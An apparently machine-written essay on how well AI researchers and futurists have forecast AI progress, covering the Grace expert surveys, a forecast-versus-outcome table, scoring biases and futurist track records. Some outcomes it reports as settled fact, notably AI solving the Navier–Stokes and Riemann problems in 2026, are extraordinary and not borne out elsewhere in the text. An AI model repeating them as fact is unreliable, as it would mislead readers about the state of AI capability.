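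### Every task and every job

In the 2023 survey, wording made the largest difference when researchers were asked about full automation. The forecast date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a gap of about seventy years. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every job, and the chance of automating all jobs by a given year can't be lower than the chance of automating all tasks by then. Yet when given a date 20 years ahead, the median researcher put the chance at 30% for tasks and 2% for jobs.

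Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had adoption in mind when they thought about jobs, but they also mention differences in how the two questions were asked. Before forecasting all jobs, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps it is easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than doing surgery. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

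Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar because it includes physical as well as intellectual work. Respondents who gave early dates may have had a lower bar in mind.

The gap was just as wide in 2016, when the two dates were 2061 and 2138. Alexander suspects in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. He found a similar inconsistency on a much smaller question in the 2016 survey. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images said 2020, but those asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%.

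Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and jobs and took medians, which moved the date for even odds to 2073. He also found that the 2047 date had been reported far more widely than the 2116 date. Both dates leave out how much the researchers disagreed. In his combined analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### The thirteen-year shift

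Grace kept the wording of the questions the same, so changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves. The forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but thirteen years earlier, to 2047, between summer 2022 and autumn 2023. Over that second period, the forecast date for all jobs being automatable moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

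ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those two surveys and are the obvious explanation for the shift. Grace and colleagues also invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but this made no notable difference to opinions. The question format doesn't explain the shift either. In 2023, researchers given the format that tends to produce later dates put a 50% chance 34 years away, which was still sooner than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

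Forecasts for the narrower tasks seem to have moved much less. For the 32 that appeared in both surveys, the date for even odds came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. But the waits shrank by similar proportions. The date for "every task" came forward by thirteen years, which cut the wait from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. A task that was six years away in 2022, and whose date came forward by a year, was about four years away in late 2023, which is also a drop of a third. So the researchers may have decided that everything would take about two thirds as long as they had thought.

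That wasn't enough for mathematics, and by Todd's account, the forecast for the hardest mathematical task moved the wrong way in the next survey. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2050, but in December 2024 they pushed that date back to about 2054.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives the year by which the typical respondent thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do each task. The 2016 and 2022 forecasts and the outcomes up to 2023 come from Alexander.

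| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Write an essay for a secondary school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
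| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Compose a song that could pass for one by Taylor Swift | 2026 | 2027 | Probably 2025, for most listeners |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
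| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | Not asked (2050 in the 2023 survey) | September 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | No known case |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | No known case |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Robots can fold clothes, but slowly |
| Beat the best Go players after only about 50,000 practice games | 2024–25 | 2032 | No known case |
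| Assemble any Lego set by hand | 2026 | 2027 | No known case |

Deciding when some of these milestones were reached takes judgement, especially for songs. In November 2025 an AI-made country song topped one of Billboard's sales charts, but that takes only a few thousand downloads, far short of the Top 40 hit in another of Grace's questions. In the same month the streaming service Deezer published a poll of 9,000 people, 97% of whom couldn't tell AI-generated music from music made by people. An experienced Taylor Swift fan would be harder to fool. On any reasonable reading, though, the forecasts for songs were off by only a year or two.

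Researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that AI would be able to write basic sorting programs in 2025, but it had already been able to do so for a year. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least even odds of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a complete payment website without help, and download and fine-tune a language model. Coding agents could do both by 2026.

### Mathematics

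The largest errors in the table all concern mathematics. In 2016 the typical respondent expected AI to need 35 years to match the best Putnam competitors, and it took nine. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's contest, in which the best human score was 90. Respondents expected AI to need 50 years to prove publishable theorems, and it took ten.

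Researchers had corrected much of this by 2022. They moved the Putnam date 24 years earlier and the date for theorems 29 years earlier, while most of their other dates moved later. The new Putnam date was only two years too late. The date for theorems was still eleven years too late, and the forecast for the famous open problems, which Grace added in 2023, was further off than either. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a wait of about 30 years, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

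The 2023 respondents also got the order of the milestones wrong. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19, prove publishable theorems in 22 and solve a famous open problem in 27. AI has now done the last two, but no robot can wire a house. The respondents seem to have ranked the tasks roughly by how few people can do them, which is a poor guide to how hard they are for machines.

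Todd expected AI to get good at hard problems with known answers, but made the subtler mistake of thinking there might be a wide gap between that and having new ideas. This was reasonable in 2025, because a model might solve a known problem by combining methods it had read about. AI crossed that gap in only months. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% in September 2026, the month of the Navier–Stokes solution.

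None of these forecasters was confusing invention with deployment, because the questions were explicitly about feasibility and a proof doesn't need customers, regulatory approval or a reorganised factory. So the second view can't explain the errors on mathematics, although it may explain part of the gap between tasks and jobs.

### What separates the early tasks from the late ones

The tasks that arrived early mostly involve reading and writing, while folding laundry and assembling Lego, which did not arrive early, require hands. This distinction fits most of the table, but Angry Birds, StarCraft and Go did not arrive early either, even though they are played on a screen.

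How quickly an attempt can be checked explains some of the remaining differences between milestones. A computer can run a sorting program and see whether the list comes out in order, and it can check a formal proof line by line. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from those that succeed. A robot that folds shirts has to finish each attempt, and then someone has to shake out the shirt before the next one. But the speed of checking doesn't explain why AI learned to write history essays early, since they can't be checked automatically, or why Angry Birds has been hard for AI, since the game keeps score.

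The amount of training data explains the result for essays. People have put billions of pages of prose and code online, including a great many essays, but no comparable record exists of how fingers feel along the seam of a shirt. Data also explains the result for Grace's Go question, which limits the machine to about as many games as a professional plays. That limit rules out the method AI used to beat the best players in 2016 and 2017, which was to practise on millions of games.

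Lack of effort probably also delayed progress on the games. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft players, which doesn't show it could beat the best of them, and the company then moved on to other work. Angry Birds has an annual competition for AI programs, but no leading laboratory has made it a priority. Grace's questions are about what a laboratory *could* do within a year, not what it chooses to do, so a 2026 laboratory would very likely count as able to beat the best Angry Birds players, and the forecast may have missed by less than the table suggests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the delay with laundry, because several well-funded companies have been working hard on it.

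Chance could produce part of the pattern too. When a forecast is mostly noise, the tasks that people expect soonest will tend to arrive later than forecast, and those they expect last will tend to arrive earlier. If *r* is the correlation between forecast and actual dates, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best estimate of the actual date is

r × (forecast date).

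For the 2022 survey, Alexander puts the correlation between the order in which researchers expected tasks to be achieved and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. With a correlation of 0.15, a task that researchers expect two standard deviations later than average should arrive only about 0.3 standard deviations later than average. The 2016 forecasts fit this pattern. StarCraft and Angry Birds were among the tasks researchers expected soonest, and both are overdue, while the two tasks they expected last arrived 26 and 40 years early.

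The researchers' most distant forecasts had the largest errors, which fits the first view, that long-term forecasts are less accurate because they look further ahead. But these forecasts were all much too late, and uncertainty about the future alone would have made some too early and others too late. The researchers had misjudged which tasks were hard, and they would have made that mistake over any time span.

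### Was the 2016 survey right?

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023 and called them "just right". By then he could judge 17 of the 32 tasks. AI had achieved six of them well before the forecast date and five within about a year of it, and six were overdue. The outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range for only one task, Angry Birds. He found this accuracy astonishing, especially for the essay forecast, since few people in 2016 would have said that AI would be writing history essays in 2023.

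He then graded the 2022 survey and was less impressed. AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than the respondents expected and none later. For eight of the nine, respondents had thought there was less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. AI had already done three of the nine before the survey began. For example, the poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but the typical respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027.

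Grace and colleagues kept the old tasks on the list whether or not AI had achieved them, so that they could compare the answers over time. Asking about tasks AI has already achieved may be unfair, since respondents may assume that they have misunderstood the question. ChatGPT provides a fairer test because it came out about three months after the 2022 survey ended. Alexander's judges decided that it could do five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Under Grace's definition the right answer was zero, because a leading laboratory could clearly have built such a system within a year.

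The forecasts look good when judged by how the 2016 dates fell on either side of events, but bad when judged by how well the 2022 respondents knew what AI could already do or was about to do. Both assessments can be correct, because a group can pass the first test by luck. Alexander suggests that researchers may pick a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard but possible task, and would pick the same number whenever anyone asked. If they always say "seven years" about essays, their answer will look accurate if they gave it seven years before the milestone and far off if they gave it the year before.

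Alexander's figures only partly support this. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would have moved six years if researchers had always named the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The forecasts do look like round guesses. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were for exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 16 were for exactly five. But a forecaster who said "ten years" in 2016 and kept to the same date would have said "four years" in 2022, which is close to five. The large corrections to the mathematics forecasts, which Alexander treats as outliers, also count against the idea that nobody was learning.

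The grading is uncertain, as he acknowledges. He counts two tasks, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but not in his table for the 2022 one. Grading them consistently would widen the contrast between the surveys, either by removing two early arrivals from the first or by adding two to the second.

Three more years of results have made the 2016 survey look worse. Most of the tasks that Alexander couldn't judge had forecast dates between 2024 and 2026, and the results are mixed, with songs roughly on time and Lego late. The two mathematics milestones arrived far earlier than forecast. Overall, the forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, but the ones that were too late missed by more years in total. Angry Birds is six years overdue, while publishable theorems arrived 40 years early. The imbalance is smaller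 when the errors are measured as ratios. The researchers expected theorems to take five times as long as they did, while Angry Birds has so far taken two and a half times as long as they expected.

In AI Impacts' account of the method, Grace calls these forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. The 2016 answers predicted fairly well how much AI would achieve in ten years, but poorly which tasks it would be able to do. They would have misled someone choosing between training as a mathematician and training as an electrician.

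## How much of the gap comes from the way forecasts are scored

Alexander found that AI had done nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. But he was grading in 2023, and the earliest date by which the respondents gave any task even odds was 2024, so no task could be late yet. Other scoring practices also distort the record, and some could make product forecasters and capability forecasters look different even if they were equally good at forecasting.

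### Early events get scored first

Suppose that at the start of 2020 a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening by the start of 2040, and that 50% is exactly right for all of them. By the start of 2026, twenty have happened. If the forecasts are scored then, those twenty count as "yes", but none of the other eighty can count as "no" because each has fourteen years left. The forecaster therefore looks far too cautious. By 2040, about thirty more milestones should have happened and about fifty will count as "no", in line with the 50% forecast.

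Lehmann (2025) named this effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever he scored the forecasts before the last deadline had passed, they looked too low.

One of his real examples is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In one area, it put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at under 10%, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. The forecast looks bad now partly because the areas that have had no large earthquake can't count in the forecasters' favour until 2038, when the 30 years end.

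Lehmann then measured the bias on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 yes-or-no events that the site had resolved by August 2024. Of these events, 35 had deadlines after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the share of forecast events that happened by 1.47 percentage points, for any given forecast. The shift is small, but it came from just 1.7% of the events. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record. Long-range AI forecasts are much more exposed to it because most of their deadlines are still in the future.

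### Counting milestones by a fixed date

The cleanest remedy is to discard every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even those already answered. This would leave very few long-range AI forecasts to score. A more practical remedy is to work out how many milestones the forecasters expected by a fixed date and compare that with the number reached by then.

This requires a probability for each year, which Lehmann thinks forecasters should give in the first place. If they haven't, one can assume that the chance is the same every year. In the invented example, a 50% chance over twenty years implies a chance over six years of

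1 − 0.5^(6/20) ≈ 19%.

The forecaster therefore expected about 19 of the 100 milestones by 2026, and 20 happened.

Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, made a count like this for 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Forecasters had, if anything, expected too much. They had given eleven of the developments at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the count. Even the lowest probabilities consistent with their answers implied that about six of those eleven would happen, and only four did. This evidence is thin, since Dillon thought that one of the other seven perhaps ought to have counted as well. Looking only at the developments that had happened would suggest that forecasters were too cautious, because six of those seven came earlier than predicted.

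The 2016 survey of AI researchers does well on this test. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, estimated that the respondents had expected AI to do about nine of the 32 tasks by early 2023, and judged that it had done ten. Their Brier score was 0.19, or 0.21 after he later changed his verdict on two tasks. When he multiplied or divided every predicted wait by 1.5, the score worsened to about 0.27. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks, it worsened to 0.31, so the respondents seem to have had some idea of which tasks would come first, although he shuffled them only once.

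The count still looks reasonable ten years after the survey. The respondents gave 28 of the tasks at least even odds of being achieved by 2026, so they should have expected at least 14 successes. Alexander counted 11 by 2023, and the two mathematics milestones and a passable imitation of Taylor Swift bring the total to at least 14.

The 2022 survey's forecasts still look poor. Respondents gave most of the nine early tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. Even if they had given all 32 tasks a 10% chance, they should have expected only about three to be achieved by then. But three of the nine had already been achieved before the survey, and ChatGPT accounts for five more, so the remaining six were closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones. Two other tasks, StarCraft and Angry Birds, are now later than forecast.

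The correction makes the most difference for mathematics. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems within fifty years, and AI did so 40 years before that date. If the yearly chance is constant, their forecast implied about a 13% chance of this happening in the first ten years, so the 40-year error is a smaller failure of foresight than it sounds. The survey had four tasks with dates after 2026. By the same calculation, respondents should have expected AI to do 0.8 of these tasks on average by now, but it has done at least two.

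The Millennium Prize forecasts come out worse. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 27 years implies a 7% chance within the first three, and the 30-year wait that researchers forecast in December 2024 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Both figures are probably too high, because people who expect a long wait usually think the yearly chance starts low and rises.

Even so, an early success can help us choose between forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a prize problem by 2040. One quarter of them said 81% and another quarter said only 30%. If the chance is the same in each of the fifteen years, these answers imply about 10% and 2% for the first year. AI solved such a problem roughly a year after the survey. This is moderate evidence for the more confident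 group, but it doesn't show that the panel's median of 60% was too low.

### Impatience pushes forecasts the other way

The surprisingly-early bias makes sound forecasts look too cautious, but impatience can make the forecasts themselves too bold. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) explains why with a best-of-three match between Alice and Bob. Alice has won the first game, and each player is equally likely to win each remaining game, so she has a 75% chance of winning the match. She has a 50% chance of winning it in the second game, but Bob can't win it before the third.

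Suppose that a forecaster receives a reward based on her Brier score as soon as the match ends, and prefers earlier rewards. She then cares more about her score if Alice wins quickly. Let *p* be the true chance that Alice wins, *e* the chance that she wins early, and *r* the extra weight the forecaster gives to an early reward. Her best announcement is

(p + er) / (1 + er).

If she values the early reward 10% more, she should announce 76% instead of 75%, and if she values it 50% more, 80%. The same forecaster would announce too low a chance for Bob.

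Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect among 202 active Metaculus forecasters. They compared events with a set date, such as elections, with events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among events given a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a set date happened, compared with 17.1% of the others. The difference remained when they balanced the topics and compared each forecaster only with themselves. They also excluded every question that wasn't yet due, so the surprisingly-early bias can't explain the difference.

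Hoga and Lehmann can't observe what forecasters privately believed, so some other bias about unscheduled events might produce the same pattern. Evidence from a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen favours impatience, because those forecasts were too low, as the theory predicts. Only about 3% of the forecasts on unscheduled events were about AI, and half of all the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect over longer waits.

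Dillon found something similar for AI over short periods. Forecasters answered 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, typically about eleven weeks away. They expected 17 or 18 of the developments to happen in time, and 11 did. Impatience is only one possible reason. Sometimes nobody had tried to improve a score, and in one case researchers met the technical standard but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

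Public commentators face the same incentive without any formal score. Someone who predicts human-level AI soon could gain a reputation for foresight within a year, while someone who predicts it no earlier than 2040 can't be proved right until then and could be proved wrong at any time. This should push public predictions towards early dates, and voluntary predictions did tend to be about a decade earlier than survey answers. But this incentive can't explain why so many capability forecasts have been too late.

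### Deadlines and delays

Suppose three people forecast when a robot will first make the beds in a working hotel, and a robot does so in January 2028.

| Forecaster | Public claim | Private best guess | Scored by deadline | Scored by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | By the end of 2027 | December 2027 | Wrong | Off by 1 month |
| Dan | By the end of 2040 | January 2038 | Right | Off by 10 years |
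| Eve | No earlier than 2028 | January 2048 | Right | Off by 20 years |

Scoring by deadline ranks Carla last, although she understood the technology best. If the robot had arrived in 2038 instead, Dan would have been the best forecaster and Carla would have been off by ten years, but the deadline column would show the same three verdicts.

Scoring by delay also works for people who give probabilities. The usual measure, which Hoga and Lehmann use, is the continuous ranked probability score:

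∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt.

Here F(t) is the stated probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score at time *t*, so the integral adds up those scores over time. For a forecaster who names a single date, the total equals the time between that date and the event. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over ten years scores 0.8 years if the event comes in the middle and 3.3 years if it comes at either end. Naming the middle date would score 0 years in the first case and 5 years in the second.

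Delay scoring can't produce a final score until the event happens. A ten-year error is also much larger relative to a two-year forecast than to a fifty-year one, which is a reason to look at ratios as well.

Up to 2028, Eve's claim makes the same prediction as the rule that nothing changes, so it can't score better than that rule. The same is true of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates. They show that he was right to doubt the enthusiasts, but someone who expected no new products at all would have been right too. Only the "by" dates he gave for a few items could show that he knew when things would happen.

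The format of a forecast affects the larger comparison because company leaders tend to give deadlines, while sceptics tend to give "no earlier than" dates or no dates at all. If a product arrives two years late, the leader's forecast is scored as wrong and the sceptic's as right, even if the sceptic privately expected the product to take another twenty years.

### Words that change their meaning

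"Driverless" has had at least two meanings since 2017, depending on whether a car may have remote helpers. Brooks now accepts the looser meaning, which allows them, for his own prediction about 50 cities. If he also applied it to the car and technology companies' old promises, some of those companies might move from "never" to "late", though they would still have missed their deadlines.

Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 is similarly hard to score, because joining the workforce could mean doing useful work or holding a job. A program that writes code for an hour and then hands it to a programmer for checking meets only the first definition.

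The definition of AGI varies even between questions on the same website. Alexander describes two from Metaculus. The easier one requires a system that can pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system that can answer questions on any subject at an expert level, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't assemble the Lego set would fail the harder one. The 2022 tournament's question about AGI by 2030 leaves the decision to Nick Bostrom instead of listing tasks, so participants had to forecast his opinion as well as the technology.

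People also tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Alan Turing anticipated something close to it. He thought people see little intelligence in behaviour they can explain, so he wanted ordinary people, rather than experts on machines, to judge his test. The habit is partly reasonable. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that engineers often build systems that do one task well without anything like general intelligence, so success at the task may show less than people expected. That is a reason to revise one's view of the task, but a forecast that named the task should still count as right.

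A precise scoring rule can also include conditions unrelated to the capability being forecast. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes both forecasts. Yudkowsky had noticed that an existing challenge required developers to publish the system's code before the contest. He called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast the technical capability instead.

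His worry was reasonable. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, but another market's resolution depended on that challenge and a separate prize. Traders staked about a million dollars on that market, and Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists trades that priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent. Publishing code and entering a prize are more like the conditions for launching a product than like mathematics. Scoring capability forecasts by that market's result would make Yudkowsky's view look too optimistic, even though it was closer to the truth than Christiano's.

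Even the prediction market on their disagreement needed interpretation. Traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano said that only the 2025 contest would count.

### Which forecasts people remember

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that forecasters systematically underestimate AI. Its examples include the MATH benchmark, school history essays, factual questions and o3's results on FrontierMath, where AI improved faster than expected. It leaves out folding laundry and Angry Birds, where progress was slower than expected. The MATH example is still good evidence because forecasters predicted a score for a fixed date, so a result below their prediction would also have counted as an error.

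Formal records also leave out some forecasts. In 2021, someone who had written many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't. If most of those questions were about developments that hadn't happened, the scored questions made AI progress look faster than it was.

Discarding vague forecasts can help sceptics in particular. A strict scorer has to leave out a sceptic's claim that AI is nowhere near understanding language, because it has no date, but can score the same person's claim that driverless taxis won't reach 50 cities before 2028. The record then includes that person's good judgement about products but not their bad judgement about capability. Enthusiasts can gain when vague forecasts are counted, because admirers can find a successful prediction in an old passage that could have meant several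 things.

Selecting people for their successes could produce the whole split that this comparison began with. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make one product forecast and one capability forecast, with an independent 30% chance of getting each right. About 300 will foresee the jump in capability, and about 210 of them will be wrong about the product. Similarly, about 210 of the 300 who are right about the product will miss the jump. Anyone who studies the successful forecasters of each kind will find that most of them failed at the other, although nobody in the group has a special talent for either.

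The illusion gets stronger when people forget the 490 commentators who were wrong both times. Among the other 510, everyone who missed the jump was right about the product, compared with only 30% of those who foresaw it, so being good at one kind of forecast seems to make people worse at the other.

Showing a real trade-off would require evidence that people who foresaw the jumps were wrong about products more often than people who didn't. The careers of Brooks, Kurzweil and Marcus can't provide that evidence, since we know their forecasts partly because they are famous.

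### Results that hold up

The strongest evidence that forecasters underestimated capability comes from questions about a benchmark score on a fixed date, which can be scored whether progress is fast or slow. The 2022 MATH question was of this kind, and the forecasts were too low. The question about Olympiad gold in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is weaker evidence. It asked participants for a year, so it was among the first results only because AI won early. Excluding it raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI results from 9.7% for all four to 12% for the other three, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%. Both groups were still surprised, and the superforecasters still did worse.

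Epoch AI's results for 2025 also had a fixed date, but they support a more modest conclusion because the median benchmark forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others. The revenue forecasts were still far too low, which is evidence against the idea that people who expect fast technical progress always overestimate commercial growth.

The errors on mathematics remain, but they are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than "40 years early" suggests, because a single early proof could have been an unlikely outcome that a sound forecast allowed for. The same reasoning doesn't excuse Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, because the best score had already reached 94% weeks before the deadline and can't fall.

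The driverless car companies missed the deadlines in their product forecasts under either meaning of "driverless", though measuring the delay would separate companies that were a few years late from those that never launched a service. Brooks's tally is weaker evidence, because caution alone was enough to get so many of his predictions right. The evidence is weakest for the claim that individuals tend to be good at one kind of forecast and bad at the other, since it depends on people we noticed because they had been right about something.

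## Which habits of reasoning went with accurate forecasts

A habit of reasoning, such as extrapolating a trend, should be easier to judge than a single forecaster, because many people use it, while one person's record depends heavily on luck and on who happens to remember it. Several reviewers have tried to find out which habits worked, mostly by re-examining forecasts from the second half of the twentieth century.

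### "The Year 2000"

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?") (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

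Under this rule, a forecast fails even if seven experts say "Okay" and only the eighth says "Not Yet", because the average is 2.125. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. If the fields were similar in size, the 80% is based on only about eleven forecasts, and judging two of them differently would change it by 18 percentage points. The advantage is probably real, though, because Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers did better than others.

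Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. But other fields had trends too, and Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who had extended them from 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and drugs than happened, and too little only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener had to guess which trend would last, without the hindsight Albright had in 2002.

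They were also far too confident. They claimed that at least one responsible expert thought each innovation very likely before 2000, and that they agreed in roughly nine cases out of ten or more. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. Giving each forecast a 92.5% chance would have earned a Brier score of 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Their wording is ambiguous, but they also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations with chances of up to 83%, so the chances for the main list must have been higher. Even 83% would have scored 0.39.

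### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned the research group Arb to score predictions from their non-fiction. He published the results in 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

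Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (including near misses). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases, while the last column counts them as wrong.

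| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right (Karnofsky) | Share right, counting ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people would read documents on their phone screens, though Asimov also expected cars to hover. Heinlein did badly. Leaving out the ambiguous one, only one of his 17 difficult predictions was right. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" but admits that he has no benchmark for judging it.

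His figures can also be split by subject, because Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Excluding ambiguous cases, the three writers together got 110 of 216 capability predictions right (51%) but only 61 of the other 173 (35%), and each writer did better on capability. The same people made both kinds of prediction over similarly long horizons, so distance in time is unlikely to explain the gap. But the predictions about society may have been harder, and most of the data comes from Clarke.

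### Luu's harsher verdict

Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reached a much gloomier conclusion later the same year. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions exactly as written, counting near misses as wrong. Ray Kurzweil scored 7% (4 out of 59), the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others couldn't be scored because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

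Since nobody on the list had done well, Luu added some people he remembered as accurate. Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Amazon and later Google, got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave no dates, but their internal memos described in detail how important the web would become. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims.

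Luu and Karnofsky's disagreement is partly about how to score forecasts. Arb accepted as "unambiguously right" a passage saying that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Luu would not have scored it, because nothing could have made it false. The scoring of near misses matters less, since the three writers still score between 28% and 40% when near misses count as misses, and Luu agrees that they did much better than the futurists he assessed.

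They also read the same ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 differently. When all the volunteers' verdicts are pooled, 12% are "true". Luu objects that volunteers skipped questions, so pooling gives some predictions more weight than others. He averaged the votes on each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". But any disagreement pulls a prediction's average towards the middle, and only 32 came out as "false" and 70 as neither.

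Karnofsky and Luu differ because they are asking different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can sometimes foresee surprising things decades ahead, and a 40% success rate is enough to show that they can. Luu asks which methods we should trust. Success rates are a poor guide to that because forecasters choose their own questions. Caplan, for example, has a perfect record largely because he is cautious.

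Luu found that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew most of their subjects superficially, and rarely examined their failures. The better ones knew their field in detail and were self-critical. Yegge, for example, said Luu had marked his predictions too generously.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Knowledge of the field did not help in the most famous early forecast about AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, beginning with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers thought that ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and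 the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer. They had divided the problem sensibly into parts and had a record of solving hard problems by building simple models first, but all the tasks turned out to be far harder than they expected.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, attacked the field in his paper "Alchemy and AI". He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess programs were a long way off. He also explained why computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient" and note that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons.

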